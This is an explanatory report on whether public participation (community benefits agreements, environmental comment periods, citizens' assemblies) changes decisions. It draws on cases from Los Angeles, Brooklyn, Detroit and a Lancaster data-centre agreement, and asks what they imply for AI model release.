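# Whether participation by affected people changes decisions, and whether it could work for AI model release

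## Three ways of giving affected people a say, and how to tell whether they matter

Public participation means involving people outside an authority or company in a decision it will make. It is common in land-use planning and environmental regulation, and parliaments and governments have also used it for national questions. Organisers usually hope for a better decision, one that more people accept, or both. These two aims are easy to confuse, because an official can point to a wide consultation whether or not it changed anything.

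An affected party is a person or group who bears the consequences of a decision, whether or not they have a formal part in making it. Three mechanisms that might give affected parties a say have a long enough record to examine: community benefits agreements, comment periods on environmental impact statements, and citizens' assemblies. They differ in who takes part and when, what participants can insist on, and what the decision-maker owes them.

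### The three mechanisms

A community benefits agreement is a contract in which a developer promises local benefits and a community coalition in return supports, or does not oppose, the project. The developer has most reason to negotiate while it still needs permits or public money, since local opposition can then delay or stop the project. The coalition's leverage is this ability to harm a decision-maker who ignores it, whether by delay, refusal, a lawsuit or publicity. Members can ask for anything the developer might concede, such as jobs, affordable housing or cash, but in most places they have no right to an agreement. Detroit is an exception, because an ordinance there obliges developers to reach one with a neighbourhood council. What the developer owes depends on the wording. The World Resources Institute's *Community Benefits Frameworks*, an analysis of 72 US agreements and plans signed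 between 2000 and 2023, found enforcement language in only 48 per cent of them. Some listed compliance with existing law, such as disability-access rules, as a benefit. A court would struggle to enforce a promise to "strive to create local jobs", whereas a Seattle agreement required the developer to pay $50,000 for each home it failed to deliver on time. The 72 also include host community agreements, which a developer signs with the municipality, and community benefits plans, which are the developer's own non-binding statements of intent.

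A comment period is a fixed time in which anyone may send written views on a draft decision or report. In the United States, it is part of environmental review. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, a federal agency must prepare an environmental impact statement, a report on effects and alternatives, before a major action with significant environmental effects. For decades, the agency took comments on what to study, published a draft, took comments again and answered them in the final version. Commenters could rely on a duty to respond, which requires the decision-maker to answer each substantive point in writing and give reasons. They could not insist on an outcome, because the Act prescribes only a procedure. The Supreme Court reaffirmed this in 2025, and the Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) repeats it.

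The duty to respond has since become less secure. In April 2025 the White House Council on Environmental Quality circulated a template for agencies' new procedures. Martin and Perls (2025) point out in *Decoding Agencies' New NEPA Procedures* that the template makes publishing the draft optional and calls for public comment only at the start, when the agency announces that it intends to prepare a statement. The template has no legal force, but several agencies have followed it closely, and in January 2026 the Council finished repealing its own government-wide rules. Practice now depends more on the agency. For one review in spring 2026, the US Navy gave the public 60 days to comment before the final version, compared with a typical 45, according to its *Public Comments* page.

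A citizens' assembly is a body of randomly selected residents who hear evidence, deliberate over several sessions and make recommendations. The authority that convenes it sets the remit, which is the question the assembly must answer and the promise about what will happen to its answer. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) describes a two-stage lottery in which organisers invite a very large number of people chosen by lot, then draw the members from those who volunteer, usually balancing the group by gender, age, geography and social background so that it broadly resembles the population. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, who compared assemblies and smaller citizens' panels and juries for the OECD in 2020, found this method in 59 per cent of cases. The average process took 3.7 full days of meetings over 6.6 weeks. Members question experts, and in about a third of cases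 they could also request information and invite speakers. The remit is nearly always advisory. By Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė's standard, the authority should respond to the members' proposals and give its reasons for accepting or rejecting them, but only some authorities are legally required to respond.

### Affected parties and representative citizens

Neighbours who sign a benefits agreement or write to an agency about a pipeline take part because the decision affects them, while assembly members are chosen by lottery to represent the public as a whole. The two groups may barely overlap. Suppose a region of one million people must decide where to put a waste incinerator, and 5,000 of them live close enough to the proposed site to smell it. A purely random assembly of 100 would include, on average, 0.5 people from that group, and there is about a 61 per cent chance that it would include none.

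Specialists disagree on whether this is a fault. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė observe that the stakeholders and advocacy groups with the most to lose tend to dominate consultations that are open to anyone, and they count this among the distortions that random selection is meant to correct. By contrast, *Democratizing AI*, a 2023 policy brief by the law professor Michele Gilman, defines participation as giving influence, including decision-making power, to the people a system is most likely to affect. The disagreement is partly about what is being decided. Residents beside the incinerator know the site and will bear most of the harm, which gives them a strong claim to a say over chimney filters and lorry routes, but a weaker claim to settle how the whole region disposes of its rubbish.

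Inviting everyone to take part does not reliably bring in the affected people either. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė cite research showing that open calls disproportionately attract older, male, well-educated and affluent people, and Gilman notes that people with several jobs, irregular hours or children to look after tend to miss public hearings. A coalition that signs a benefits agreement may represent only part of its neighbourhood, and most of the agreements that the World Resources Institute examined contain no explanation of how the parties chose the benefits or who would qualify for them. Assemblies can call affected people as witnesses, but witnesses do not vote. The problem is smaller when a decision affects nearly everyone, as a national income tax does, because a random sample of the public is then also a sample of the affected people.

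### How a decision can change

In the incinerator case, the authority could abandon the plan, replace it with another option such as a different site or a recycling plant, or modify it by specifying a smaller furnace. It could also leave the plant as designed and offset the harm, through mitigation such as better filters or through payments to the neighbours. Or it could build what it first proposed and find that fewer people object. Greater acceptance of a decision, whether or not its content changed, is called legitimation.

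Researchers who lump these results together produce figures that are hard to compare. *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava and Thogmartin, 2025), a study of US impact statements, counts changed alternatives, newly preferred alternatives and revised mitigation plans separately. The distinction also matters to the people affected, because a family that opposed an incinerator and received double glazing has gained something, but not what it asked for.

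Critics have long complained that participation can give officials the appearance of consent without changing their decisions. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) ranked participation on eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top, using examples from US urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes. She classed consultation, the fourth rung, as "tokenism", because people who are heard have no power to ensure that officials heed them, and called consultation on its own a "window-dressing ritual". On her scale, a comment period is on the fourth rung, an advisory assembly is on the fifth at best, and a negotiated agreement is on the sixth, which she called partnership.

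The Scottish Government's *Public participation in policymaking* acknowledges that the charge of tokenism is still common. But the ladder ranks the power that participants hold, which does not always match their effect on decisions. Arnstein described a case in Denver where consultation changed the plan. Planners had assumed that poor residents needed consumer education. Residents explained that the expensive local shops also gave them credit and cashed their cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

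### Adoption rate and causal impact

The causal impact of participation is the difference between the decision an authority made and the one it would have made without the participation. Nobody can observe the second decision, so researchers use substitutes, and they do not all mean the same thing by impact. In *Deliberation and Policy-Making*, Jacquet and Van der Does (2020) found three senses in the literature: agreement between recommendations and decisions, consideration during policy-making, and lasting structural change.

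Agreement is the easiest of these to measure. A researcher compares the recommendations with later policy documents and calculates the share that match, called the adoption rate. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, for instance, found implementation data for 55 cases. Authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76 per cent of these cases, and none in 11 per cent. These figures are encouraging, but we cannot tell from them what the authorities would have done anyway.

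An invented example shows how an adoption rate can overstate an assembly's influence. An assembly issues 100 recommendations, and two years later 70 of them match government policy, an adoption rate of 70 per cent. But ministers had already planned 40 of those 70 measures before the assembly first met. If they would have gone ahead regardless, at most 30 recommendations made a difference. The true number could be lower, even zero, because a lobby group, a court ruling or a bargain between coalition parties may account for some or all of those 30.

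Something similar happened in Brussels, where the regional parliament convened 40 residents in 2017 to advise on a ten-year transport plan. *Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation* (Vrydagh 2022) compared the residents' 74 ideas with the first version of the plan, and with what the governing coalition and the transport minister's party had published in 2014. Forty-eight ideas (65 per cent) matched the plan at least partly. These included 35 of the 44 ideas that fitted the earlier published positions, and 13 of the 30 that did not appear in them. Vrydagh interprets this as a degree of cherry-picking, which means adopting only the recommendations that the decision-maker already favoured. Even the figure of 13 may overstate the panel's influence, because Vrydagh had no access to the planners' unpublished intentions, and the planners he interviewed could not recall learning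 a single new idea from the panel.

The interviews also suggest that the panel may have had more impact than the arithmetic shows. Officials gave reasons for some rejections. When residents asked for a road toll that only non-residents would pay, for example, officials replied that European law ruled it out, though Vrydagh leaves open whether such reasons were sometimes pretexts. More importantly, the plan took a position against cars at a time when the press was attacking the transport administration, and officials used the panel's support to win over opponents. Vrydagh (2023) judges in a later summary, *Unravelling a Mystery*, that officials would probably not have dared to propose such an ambitious plan if the panel had favoured the status quo. If he is right, the panel's main effect was to save measures already on the agenda, which the subtraction in the invented example discards. This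 evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from seven interviews with people close to the process, held more than three years after the panel met. Still, prior plans should count as evidence against impact only where they were likely to survive without the panel.

Relying on agencies' own accounts is another source of error. Stava and Thogmartin measure influence by the changes that agencies attribute to public comments. This is reasonable because agencies know their own records, but an agency that must respond to comments and could be sued has an interest in showing that it listened. It may credit commenters with a change that its engineers had already decided on. This is an inference from incentives, not a finding that agencies exaggerate.

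The choice of cases can also mislead, since a reader who knows only the celebrated assemblies is likely to expect too much of an ordinary one. *The failure to examine failures in democratic innovation* (Spada and Ryan, 2017) sorted 151 empirical articles on deliberation, published in seven journals over roughly a decade. Sixty-four per cent presented best practices, and only seven articles examined cases that their own authors regarded as failures. Spada and Ryan doubt that this reflects reality, noting that about half of Brazil's participatory budgeting schemes, in which residents help to allocate public money, did not last four years. They attribute part of the imbalance to the firms that run such processes, which need favourable evaluations to survive and increasingly ask academics to sign confidentiality agreements. Their coding was not blind, and the sample is small. Still, later work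 gives little reassurance, as *Opening Up?* (Muradova, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 1 per cent of articles in the field replicated an earlier study.

Anticipation, by contrast, hides real influence. Officials who foresee an outcry may redesign or drop a project before any comment period opens. Gilman reports that the prospect of public disapproval during environmental review can lead agencies to abandon projects. Researchers who start from published statements will miss those projects, and those who compare drafts with final versions will miss concessions made before the draft. Few recorded changes can therefore mean either that officials didn't listen or that they listened early. Telling the two apart requires evidence of what happened before the formal process began, such as internal plans, earlier designs or interviews.

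Developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, decide whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards to release them. These decisions can affect people who have no part in making them. Gilman argued in 2023 that the advisory councils and consultants engaged by large technology companies did not give those people any power, and that decades of practice in fields such as environmental review offered lessons on how to give them some.

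## Community benefits agreements in Los Angeles, Brooklyn and Detroit

A coalition negotiating a benefits agreement can refuse to sign, but it is unclear how much it gains from this power. In 2010 the planning scholar Laura Wolf-Powers noted that there was little evidence that such agreements brought residents more than developers would have provided anyway. In *What Do Community Benefits Agreements Deliver?* (2015), Marantz looked for that evidence in a Los Angeles agreement that advocates treat as a model.

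### Los Angeles

In May 2000 the owners of the Staples Center, a sports arena in downtown Los Angeles, announced plans to surround it with hotels, shops, offices, entertainment venues and homes. The land lay among some of the city's poorest neighbourhoods. The developer, Anschutz Entertainment Group (AEG), needed the city council's approval and stood to gain from city subsidies, which officials valued at $82 million in 2005.

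Local organisers responded by forming the Figueroa Corridor Coalition for Economic Justice. At its largest it had 29 member organisations, including two trade unions, and about 300 people who lived near the arena. The unions gave it political influence. It could also threaten to sue under the California Environmental Quality Act, which allows outside groups to challenge a city's analysis of a project's effects and so delay construction.

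The alliance with the unions also limited what the coalition could ask for. The president of the hotel workers' union expected the project to create many permanent union jobs and was wary of delaying it. Some coalition members wanted to rethink the whole district to suit the surrounding neighbourhoods, but the coalition obtained compensation without changing the project's basic design. Most of its proposals for reducing environmental harm also failed.

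The coalition and AEG signed the agreement in 2001. Coalition members promised to speak in favor of the project at public hearings and to give up certain legal claims, including environmental ones. AEG accepted both binding duties and non-binding goals, which would also apply to anyone who later bought or leased AEG's land in the district. A companion contract allowed the coalition to enforce the terms in court without the city's help. Three months later, the council approved the project and wrote the benefits agreement into its own contract with AEG.

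Marantz used public records and 30 interviews to check whether the developers had complied with the main clauses, and whether a law or another contract would have produced the same result.

| Clause | Binding? | Outcome by 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of jobs in the district to be "living wage jobs" | No | AEG reported meeting the goal in 2013; earlier years unknown |
| Annual report to the city on living-wage jobs | Yes | No report until 2014 |
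| Half of the jobs filled in any six months to go to targeted applicants, such as poor residents within three miles | No | Unknown |
| Annual reports on that hiring, from a non-profit organisation | Unclear | The city had no record of any |
| Up to $100,000 for the non-profit running the hiring programme | Yes | AEG complied |
| Notice of prospective tenants, and meetings with them | Yes | AEG complied, but an AEG executive said the meetings did not affect the choice of tenants |
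| Affordable homes equal to 20% of the homes built in the district | Unclear | Developers complied, largely by part-funding homes elsewhere |
| Up to $650,000 in interest-free loans to non-profit housing developers | Yes | AEG complied |
| Priority for family homes when building off-site | Unclear | 200 of 377 units were in a dormitory |
| $1 million for parks and recreation, after a study of local needs | Yes | AEG complied |
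| Parks and recreation projects to open within five years of the study | Unclear | Park on time; recreation centre almost six years late |

The clauses on wages and hiring were the weakest. If the share of living-wage jobs fell below 56 per cent for two years in a row, and AEG had also broken certain procedural duties, it had to meet the coalition and discuss further steps. AEG filed its first wage report in 2014, on the day Marantz emailed its lawyer to ask for one. According to that report, 3,430 of the district's 4,667 jobs in 2013, or 73.5 per cent, met the living-wage standard. The agreement excluded jobs at the arena itself, but AEG had counted 613 of them on the grounds that those employees also worked elsewhere in the district. Without them the share is 69.6 per cent, just below the goal.

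It is also doubtful that the agreement produced these wages. The city's 1997 living-wage law probably covered many of the employers. Any job under a union contract counted as a living-wage job, whatever it paid, and the hotels, which reported 1,089 such jobs, had union contracts. Other tenants included a law firm and a broadcaster, which had to pay well to attract staff. In the district's restaurants and cafés, only 237 of 1,213 jobs qualified.

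Fourteen years after the agreement was signed, Marantz found no public evidence showing whether local people got the work, which was one of its central promises. He asked AEG, the city clerk and the non-profit responsible for the hiring reports, but none of them produced a report. A study by Saito and Truong had concluded that AEG met the hiring goals, but Marantz points out that it contained no figures for the whole project over any six-month period.

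The housing commitment used the phrase "develop or cause to be developed" without defining it. The city's original contract made up for this by denying AEG permits for more than 250 market-rate homes until at least 40 affordable ones existed. After AEG sold some of the land, the city revised the contract in 2005 and limited the developers' future contribution to $40,000 for each affordable home. Coalition members objected that this was too little to build one, but the vague wording of the commitment left them with little legal recourse. Marantz estimates that the developers contributed about $13.2 million in total, roughly a tenth of the cost of the 366 homes they helped to fund. Most of the rest came from public sources and banks.

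The coalition also gave up part of what it had won. One of the new developers wanted credit for 200 dormitory units for young people in job training. The coalition's lawyer argued that this broke the promise to put family homes first. The coalition agreed not to pursue this objection, and in return AEG and the other developer's parent company each paid $200,000 to a community land trust, a non-profit that holds land for purposes such as affordable housing.

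To judge what might have happened without the agreement, Marantz looked at Metropolitan Lofts, a block of 264 apartments one street away whose developer had no agreement with a community coalition. Because the building received federal tax credits, the city's redevelopment agency required it to reserve 20 per cent of its apartments for households on very low incomes, a stricter rule than the one in the agreement. But Metropolitan Lofts had no apartments with three or four bedrooms, while the projects credited to the agreement had 84. The agreement probably did not make the housing cheaper, but it may have made some of it large enough for families. A comparison with one neighbouring building is weak evidence of the agreement's effect, though stronger than a list of kept promises.

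The $1 million for parks may not have been extra money either. AEG could ask the city to deduct it from the fees that developers usually pay for parks, and the coalition had promised to support the request. Some members were content with this. One of their lawyers told Marantz that they wanted money the coalition could control, because fees paid to the city disappeared into an account and "no one ever saw [them] again".

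This distrust had some basis. A 1998 evaluation called the city's enforcement of its living-wage law "remarkably passive". Later audits found that the redevelopment agency did a poor job of securing the benefits developers had promised in exchange for subsidies, and that the parks department was slow to spend its fees. Marantz concludes that a community benefits agreement can help residents hold developers to duties that a city enforces unevenly. The evidence is stronger for parks, where the money reached poor neighbourhoods nearby, than for wages. The coalition had gained its own right to sue over the living-wage law, but Marantz found no sign that it ever used that right, and nobody seems to have demanded the missing wage reports before he did.

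### Brooklyn

In 2003 the developer Forest City Ratner proposed Atlantic Yards, an arena and a cluster of towers on and around a railyard in Brooklyn. In June 2005 it signed a benefits agreement with eight community groups. The company promised to reserve half of the rental housing for low- and moderate-income tenants, give 35 per cent of construction jobs to minority workers, and open the arena to community groups for at least ten events a year. Each group had its own area of work. ACORN, for instance, was to work on housing, and BUILD was to manage jobs.

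Several signatories of the Atlantic Yards agreement in Brooklyn took money from the developer. *Still No Compliance Monitor At Brooklyn's Atlantic Yards* (Campbell, 2012) lists press reports of nearly $150,000 for BUILD and $50,000 for a neighbourhood alliance. It also cites a leaked 2008 letter outlining $1.4 million in loans and grants for ACORN, which was then close to bankruptcy. The director of an education consortium told Atlantic Yards Report (2006), a blog by the journalist Norman Oder, that her group had received $350,000 and had discussed the developer's support before it signed. Oder's *If "There Really Is No Accountability," as Per Former ESD Executive* reports that a Forest City executive wrote "THEY WORK FOR US" about one signatory in an email that emerged in litigation.

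A group that has to run a training programme needs funds, but Julian Gross, a lawyer who specialises in these agreements, told Campbell that people in the field usually regard payments from developers to signatories as a conflict of interest. Atlantic Yards Report (2006) contrasts such payments with the practice in Los Angeles, where signatories agree not to take a developer's money. The contrast is only partial, because the Los Angeles coalition dropped its objection to the dormitory in return for payments to a land trust associated with it.

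According to City Limits, a New York news site, the developer chose the signatories itself, and only a few had any record in the fields assigned to them. This left out the neighbourhood's critics of the project. Arana Hankin, the project's first director at Empire State Development, the state authority in charge, later argued that most residents had nobody to speak for them in an organised way, because the agreement served a small part of the population and the activists outside it cared mainly about quality of life and only mildly about affordable housing. Oder only partly agrees, because those activists were living beside an enormous building site and have since made housing their main demand.

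#### The missing monitor

Enforcement depended on an independent compliance monitor, whom the developer and the eight groups were to hire together "as soon as reasonably practicable". In 2008 a company executive told the public that the agreement had "teeth in the form of substantial legally enforceable penalties". When Campbell investigated in January 2012, nearly two years after work on the site began, the post was still vacant. One person close to the negotiations told him that the chosen candidate had thought the $100,000 salary too low. The same person admitted that community groups also wanted to wait, because a monitor would have checked whether they were meeting their own duties. Those duties included setting up councils through which the public could comment, and none of the four groups that Campbell reached had done so. Oder's *Atlantic Yards in 2025* confirms that the post was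 never filled.

By about 2022 most of the signatories had closed or become dormant. City Limits also reported that the agreement had no clause making later owners responsible. That may overstate the problem, since Atlantic Yards Report's *Did the Community Benefits Agreement survive the Greenland deal?* (2017) found a line in a later sale contract that transferred the agreement to a joint venture led by the Chinese company Greenland. Even so, the transfer is of little use because few of the organisations entitled to enforce the agreement are still active. Ten trainees did sue Forest City Ratner and BUILD, alleging that a training scheme was a sham and never led to the apprenticeships they expected, and settled for more than $300,000.

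#### The housing in 2025 and 2026

The housing promise had no deadline or financial penalty until 2014, when the state reached a settlement with BrooklynSpeaks, a coalition that was not among the eight signatories. The state agreed that 2,250 affordable apartments would be ready by May 2025 and that the developer would owe $2,000 a month for each one not ready by then. Greenland, by then in charge, was 876 apartments short at the deadline, which made the penalty about $1.75 million a month.

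The state did not collect the damages, and officials told Gothamist (2025) that Greenland had threatened to sue if they tried. BrooklynSpeaks and several local lawmakers replied that the state had no right to waive the money on its own, and Brand (2025) reported that they might go to court themselves. In October 2025 the state endorsed a new team, the investment firm Cirrus and the developer LCOR, which had acquired the remaining sites, and accepted $12 million in instalments. BrooklynSpeaks' *In the new Atlantic Yards plan, the public pays more* estimates that the full damages would have reached nearly $180 million by the time the homes were finished. According to The Real Deal's *Cirrus, LCOR Taking Over Pacific Park* (2025), the state could still revive the penalties if the two sides had not signed a memorandum on the project by 31 July 2026, but they signed one on 28 July.

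The memorandum is not binding. Under its terms, according to Oder's *Belatedly Released State Document Suggests Subsidies Would Exceed $700M*, the project would grow from 6,430 apartments to 8,812. Only 366 of the additional 2,382 would be affordable, which would cut the affordable share of the whole project from 35 to 30 per cent. The state would subsidise the platform over the railyard, which earlier developers were supposed to finance themselves, and the last towers might not be ready until 2042 or later. Gib Veconi, a member of the project's advisory board, told Miller (2026), in *ESD pitches $5B plan to complete Pacific Park*, that the plan again leaves the most difficult and expensive sites until last, which he blames for the failure of two earlier developers. The state's approval process was starting by September 2026, according to City Limits' *In Atlantic Yards Reboot, New Developers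 Seek More Subsidies* (2026).

The 2005 agreement may still have had some effect on the plan. ACORN's director helped shape its housing terms, which were more demanding than those in the state's contract, which defined "affordable" loosely. More than 1,300 affordable homes had been built or were under way by 2022, although most of those completed were for moderate-income tenants and some could rent for over $3,000 a month. The agreement's benefit to the developer is clearer. Speakers praised it at the 2006 public hearing on the project's environmental statement, and the company obtained its approvals long before anyone could check whether it had kept its promises.

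### Detroit

In Los Angeles and Brooklyn, residents obtained an agreement because the developer decided it needed one. Detroit made the negotiation compulsory. In November 2016 voters there chose between two versions of a community benefits ordinance. *Detroit's Community Benefits Ordinance*, a World Resources Institute working paper by Saha, Fraser and colleagues (2024), compares the two. A coalition of community groups proposed requiring a binding contract with local representatives for any project worth $15 million or more that received at least $300,000 in tax incentives. The city council's milder alternative, supported by the mayor and the business community, applied only to projects worth at least $75 million that also received $1 million or more in tax relief or city land. The council's version won 53 per cent of the vote.

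Once a project qualifies, the city's planning department maps the area it will affect and invites the residents to a public meeting. They nominate candidates for a nine-member neighbourhood advisory council but elect only two members. The planning department picks four and city council members pick three. The advisory council then presents a list of requests, and the developer accepts each one, proposes a change or rejects it with reasons. After the advisory council votes on the result, the package goes to the city council for approval. The final contract is between the developer and the city, so residents, unlike the Los Angeles coalition, have no independent right to enforce it.

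Saha and colleagues interviewed seven people, including five who had served on advisory councils, and watched recordings of all nine meetings for one project. They did not set out to cover the developers' side, and their sample is too small to show how common any complaint is. But several of the criticisms match those in earlier research and press reports.

One of them is time, since volunteers usually have two to three months from the choice of members to the agreement to understand a large development, consult their neighbours and bargain with professionals. Saha and colleagues recommend paying them, giving them legal help and letting them choose a neutral mediator. At present the planning director acts as facilitator, and one former member said of the city's officials that "they're actually very much on the side of the developer". Saha and colleagues also cite Wolf-Powers, who observed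 in 2010 that local governments tend to favour developers. Detroit's officials reply that residents nominate every candidate and that the appointments help to balance each council by background and location. In 2021 the city raised the minimum number of meetings from one to five, and some recent projects have had nine. In the same round of reforms, the city council refused to lower the threshold to $50 million.

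The city's civil rights department enforces the ordinance. It asks developers for progress reports twice a year and publishes the results, but it cannot impose fines. The city council can reclaim subsidies, cancel land sales or sue, but Saha and colleagues' interviewees knew of no case in which it had punished a developer. The 11 projects negotiated between 2017 and 2021 carry more than 375 commitments, while in early 2020 the department had a single employee to monitor compliance. City officials say that developers generally comply, and that those who fall behind usually recover after a warning. But the carmaker Stellantis persistently broke one of its commitments and was not penalized.

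The ordinance has produced agreements on jobs and affordable housing for all 11 projects. Ford's renovation of Michigan Central Station, for example, came with $2.5 million for the city's affordable housing fund, $5 million for job training and $2.5 million for neighbourhood improvements. Nobody has yet established how much of this would have happened anyway. Residents complained to Saha and colleagues that developers presented some benefits as concessions even though they did not depend on the project, and that the gains were small compared with the subsidies. The researchers found no systematic figures to test these complaints. The ordinance does provide a negotiation for neighbourhoods that have no unions or experienced lawyers to demand one. However, the advisory council has little of the Los Angeles coalition's leverage, because the city appoints most of the council's members and arranges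 the talks.

### Who negotiates, and who can enforce the result

The law professor Vicki Been sees these weaknesses as reasons for caution about community benefits agreements in general. Her *Community Benefits Agreements* (2010) advises local governments to keep the agreements out of their planning decisions unless the negotiations are open, the negotiators represent and answer to the community, and the terms are lawful and enforceable. Her concern about representation applies to Brooklyn, where nobody elected the eight groups whose signatures helped to present the project as one the neighbourhood wanted. *Community Benefits Agreements in a Value Capture Context*, a chapter published by the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy, records other critics' stronger complaints that developers use the agreements to buy political support and get around the established planning process.

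Having elected officials negotiate an agreement does not ensure that it helps the people affected. When the New York Yankees built a new stadium in the Bronx, only the borough president and local members of the city council signed the benefits agreement. A newspaper investigation in 2017 found that the resulting fund had neglected residents near the stadium and sent money to other, often wealthier parts of the Bronx. The agreement called for annual reports on the spending, but the public never saw any, and a former administrator told City Limits that nobody wrote them during his time there. By 2022, all the politicians who signed the agreement had left office.

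Supporters of benefits agreements answer that without a private contract, residents could not enforce a developer's promises themselves. According to Good Jobs First's *Key Reforms*, the usual practice is to copy the agreement into the developer's contract with the city, so that both officials and community groups can enforce it. This argument is serious because a coalition with its own right to sue does not have to wait for officials to act, and officials were the weak point in two of the cases above. New York State declined to collect a penalty that it had agreed to in writing, and Detroit's council has never used its powers against a developer.

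A community group can enforce an agreement only if the group still exists and is willing to sue. John Goldstein, a consultant who has worked on many agreements, told City Limits that strong organising matters most because it means many neighbours will be watching. He also thinks city agencies are better placed to check promises about jobs, since they can inspect payroll records. He noted that contractors at Detroit's Little Caesars Arena incurred more than $5 million in fines for using 25 per cent local labour when the rules required 50.

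Groups that have the right to sue to enforce an agreement may choose to settle instead, as happened recently near Atlantic Yards. In 2022 the developer of two sites on Atlantic Avenue promised to make 35 per cent of the apartments affordable. Interest rates then rose, the owner cited higher costs, and the non-profit partners whom a council member had recruited agreed to renegotiate, according to City Limits' *How a 35% Affordable Housing Pledge in Brooklyn Was Torpedoed* (2026). The affordable share in the two buildings is now the standard 25 per cent.

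In *Bait and switch?*, Engquist (2026) defends the outcome on the grounds that the original terms had become unviable and the developer donated a third site for 46 affordable homes, which brings the total back to 35 per cent across all three sites. If the alternative was two empty lots, the non-profits may have made a sensible choice. But they made it quietly and on behalf of people who had no vote on it, which is close to what Been warned about. Groups that can enforce a private promise can also trade it for something else, as the Los Angeles coalition did with its family homes.

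The Kingsbridge Armory, a large disused military building in the Bronx, is a more favourable test. The city council voted down a plan to turn it into a shopping centre in December 2009, according to a City of New York planning report, so later developers had reason to take local opposition seriously. The council approved a new redevelopment in October 2025. By then the developer had signed an agreement with more than 30 local organisations. The agreement, which the New York City Council (2025) valued at $130 million, includes a 30-day period in which employers may hire only Bronx residents. The coalition's own lawyers, from a clinic at the City University of New York's law school, advised its negotiators and drafted the final text (Hanks, 2026). One long-established member also obtained a community ownership stake of up to 20 per cent, according to the Bronx Times' *Kingsbridge Armory developer,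 local nonprofit announce community ownership agreement* (2025).

These arrangements answer several of Been's objections. The coalition is far broader than the one in Brooklyn, it had independent legal advice, and part-ownership should give at least one signatory a reason to keep monitoring the project after construction ends. But the negotiators are still unelected, and the $130 million is a valuation announced by politicians who supported the deal. It is too early to know whether the signatories would sue over a broken promise. An earlier plan to turn the armory into an ice-sports centre also came with a benefits agreement, but the project failed before its agreement could be tested, and the city had to invite new bids for the building.

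## Data centres and the towns asked to host them

Companies train and run AI models in data centres, large buildings full of computers that need land, a lot of electricity and often water. A developer needs permission from public authorities, several of them local, to build one. People who live near a proposed site can therefore press their own council to refuse, which gives them leverage that few others affected by AI have. How much residents gain from this leverage depends largely on which approvals the council still controls when they learn of the project.

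### What a town can and cannot decide

A town's main power is over land use. Its zoning rules determine what may be built where, and its officials approve site plans and issue building permits. Some projects also need a council to rezone farmland or authorise bonds. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, argues that local governments are really the only bodies that can reject a data centre (Michigan Public, *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that*, 2026).

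State law limits this power. The vice president of Lancaster's council told residents at a meeting that a Pennsylvania city cannot ban a type of land use unless the legislature allows it (Mahfuz, 2026, *Lancaster City Council votes to pass amendment to regulate data centers*). Other bodies decide much of what residents worry about. According to Keystone Newsroom, a data centre in Lancaster that used more than 20,000 gallons of water a day would need approval from the Susquehanna River Basin Commission. The state's Public Utility Commission helps decide whether data centres or ordinary customers pay for new power lines.

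State and federal permits govern air pollution. In June 2026 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency said the agency would set no national requirements for the AI industry, and left the choice of good practice to states and local communities. Existing permit rules still apply, and private groups can sue over breaches. A client alert by the law firm Crowell & Moring describes one such case, in which the civil rights organisation NAACP and two environmental groups accused the AI company xAI of running 57 gas turbines without permits at a data centre in South Memphis. The Department of Justice then asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that private citizens cannot bring such suits over the government's objections. Crowell & Moring thought the court was unlikely to agree. If it did, residents would lose one of their few sources of leverage that do not depend on their council.

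### A signed agreement in Lancaster, Pennsylvania

In February 2025 Lancaster's zoning officer advised a group of developers that the city's existing rules permitted data centres on two sites, one of them a former printing plant. Frank Arcoleo, a member of the campaign group Lancaster Stands Up, told Keystone Newsroom that officials had quietly classified the buildings as warehouses. Arcoleo appealed, but days before the hearing the developers sued, arguing that nobody could appeal against the officer's decision. They started construction while the case was in court.

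The city meanwhile negotiated a community benefits agreement with the sites' three owners, all affiliates of the developer Chirisa Technology Parks. The council was due to vote on it on 20 November 2025, according to WHP 580's *Lancaster Council Votes on Data Center Agreement* (2025). Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* calls the signed agreement the first specifically for a data centre, as far as its author knows. The agreement covers three buildings on two campuses, totalling about two million square feet, and lasts 20 years. The table gives its main terms from the November draft, City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025).

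| Subject | What the owners promise | Limits of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million for local economic development and $10 million for the city's clean-energy fund | Falls due in stages, as the two buildings on the eastern campus obtain finance and open |
| Electricity | All of it from clean sources | Owners may buy renewable energy credits instead of clean power, and a ten-year contract satisfies the duty for all 20 years |
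| Water | No more than 20,000 gallons of municipal water a day at each campus | No efficiency standard for the cooling system |
| Noise | No louder than the existing background level at nearby homes and parks | After the initial tests, the city can demand a new one only once every two years |
| Jobs | "Good faith efforts" to hire local people | No minimum number or share |

The city and the foundation that manages the economic fund may not receive the full $20 million. Each of the two eastern buildings accounts for $10 million, so they would receive half if the developers built only one. The western building adds nothing under this part of the draft. Apart from an early payment of $250,000 for planning, an owner owes nothing until it has closed a construction loan, started building and obtained every approval with no appeal pending. Under that wording, a resident who challenges a permit in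 court could delay the benefits for everyone else.

Only the city can enforce the agreement, because the draft rules out enforcement by any third party. The draft gives the city considerable powers. The owners must back their payments with a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay, or with a corporate guarantee if the city accepts one. With a letter of credit, Lancaster could collect a missed payment without suing, unlike New York State at Atlantic Yards. For other breaches, the city can go to court after a notice period, and City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement* says it can seek an order to stop operations. Anyone who buys a site must take on the duties. But residents have no right to sue like the one the Los Angeles coalition won, and Lancaster Stands Up says it received the text only two days before the vote. The committee that will spend the economic fund has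 no seat reserved for a community representative.

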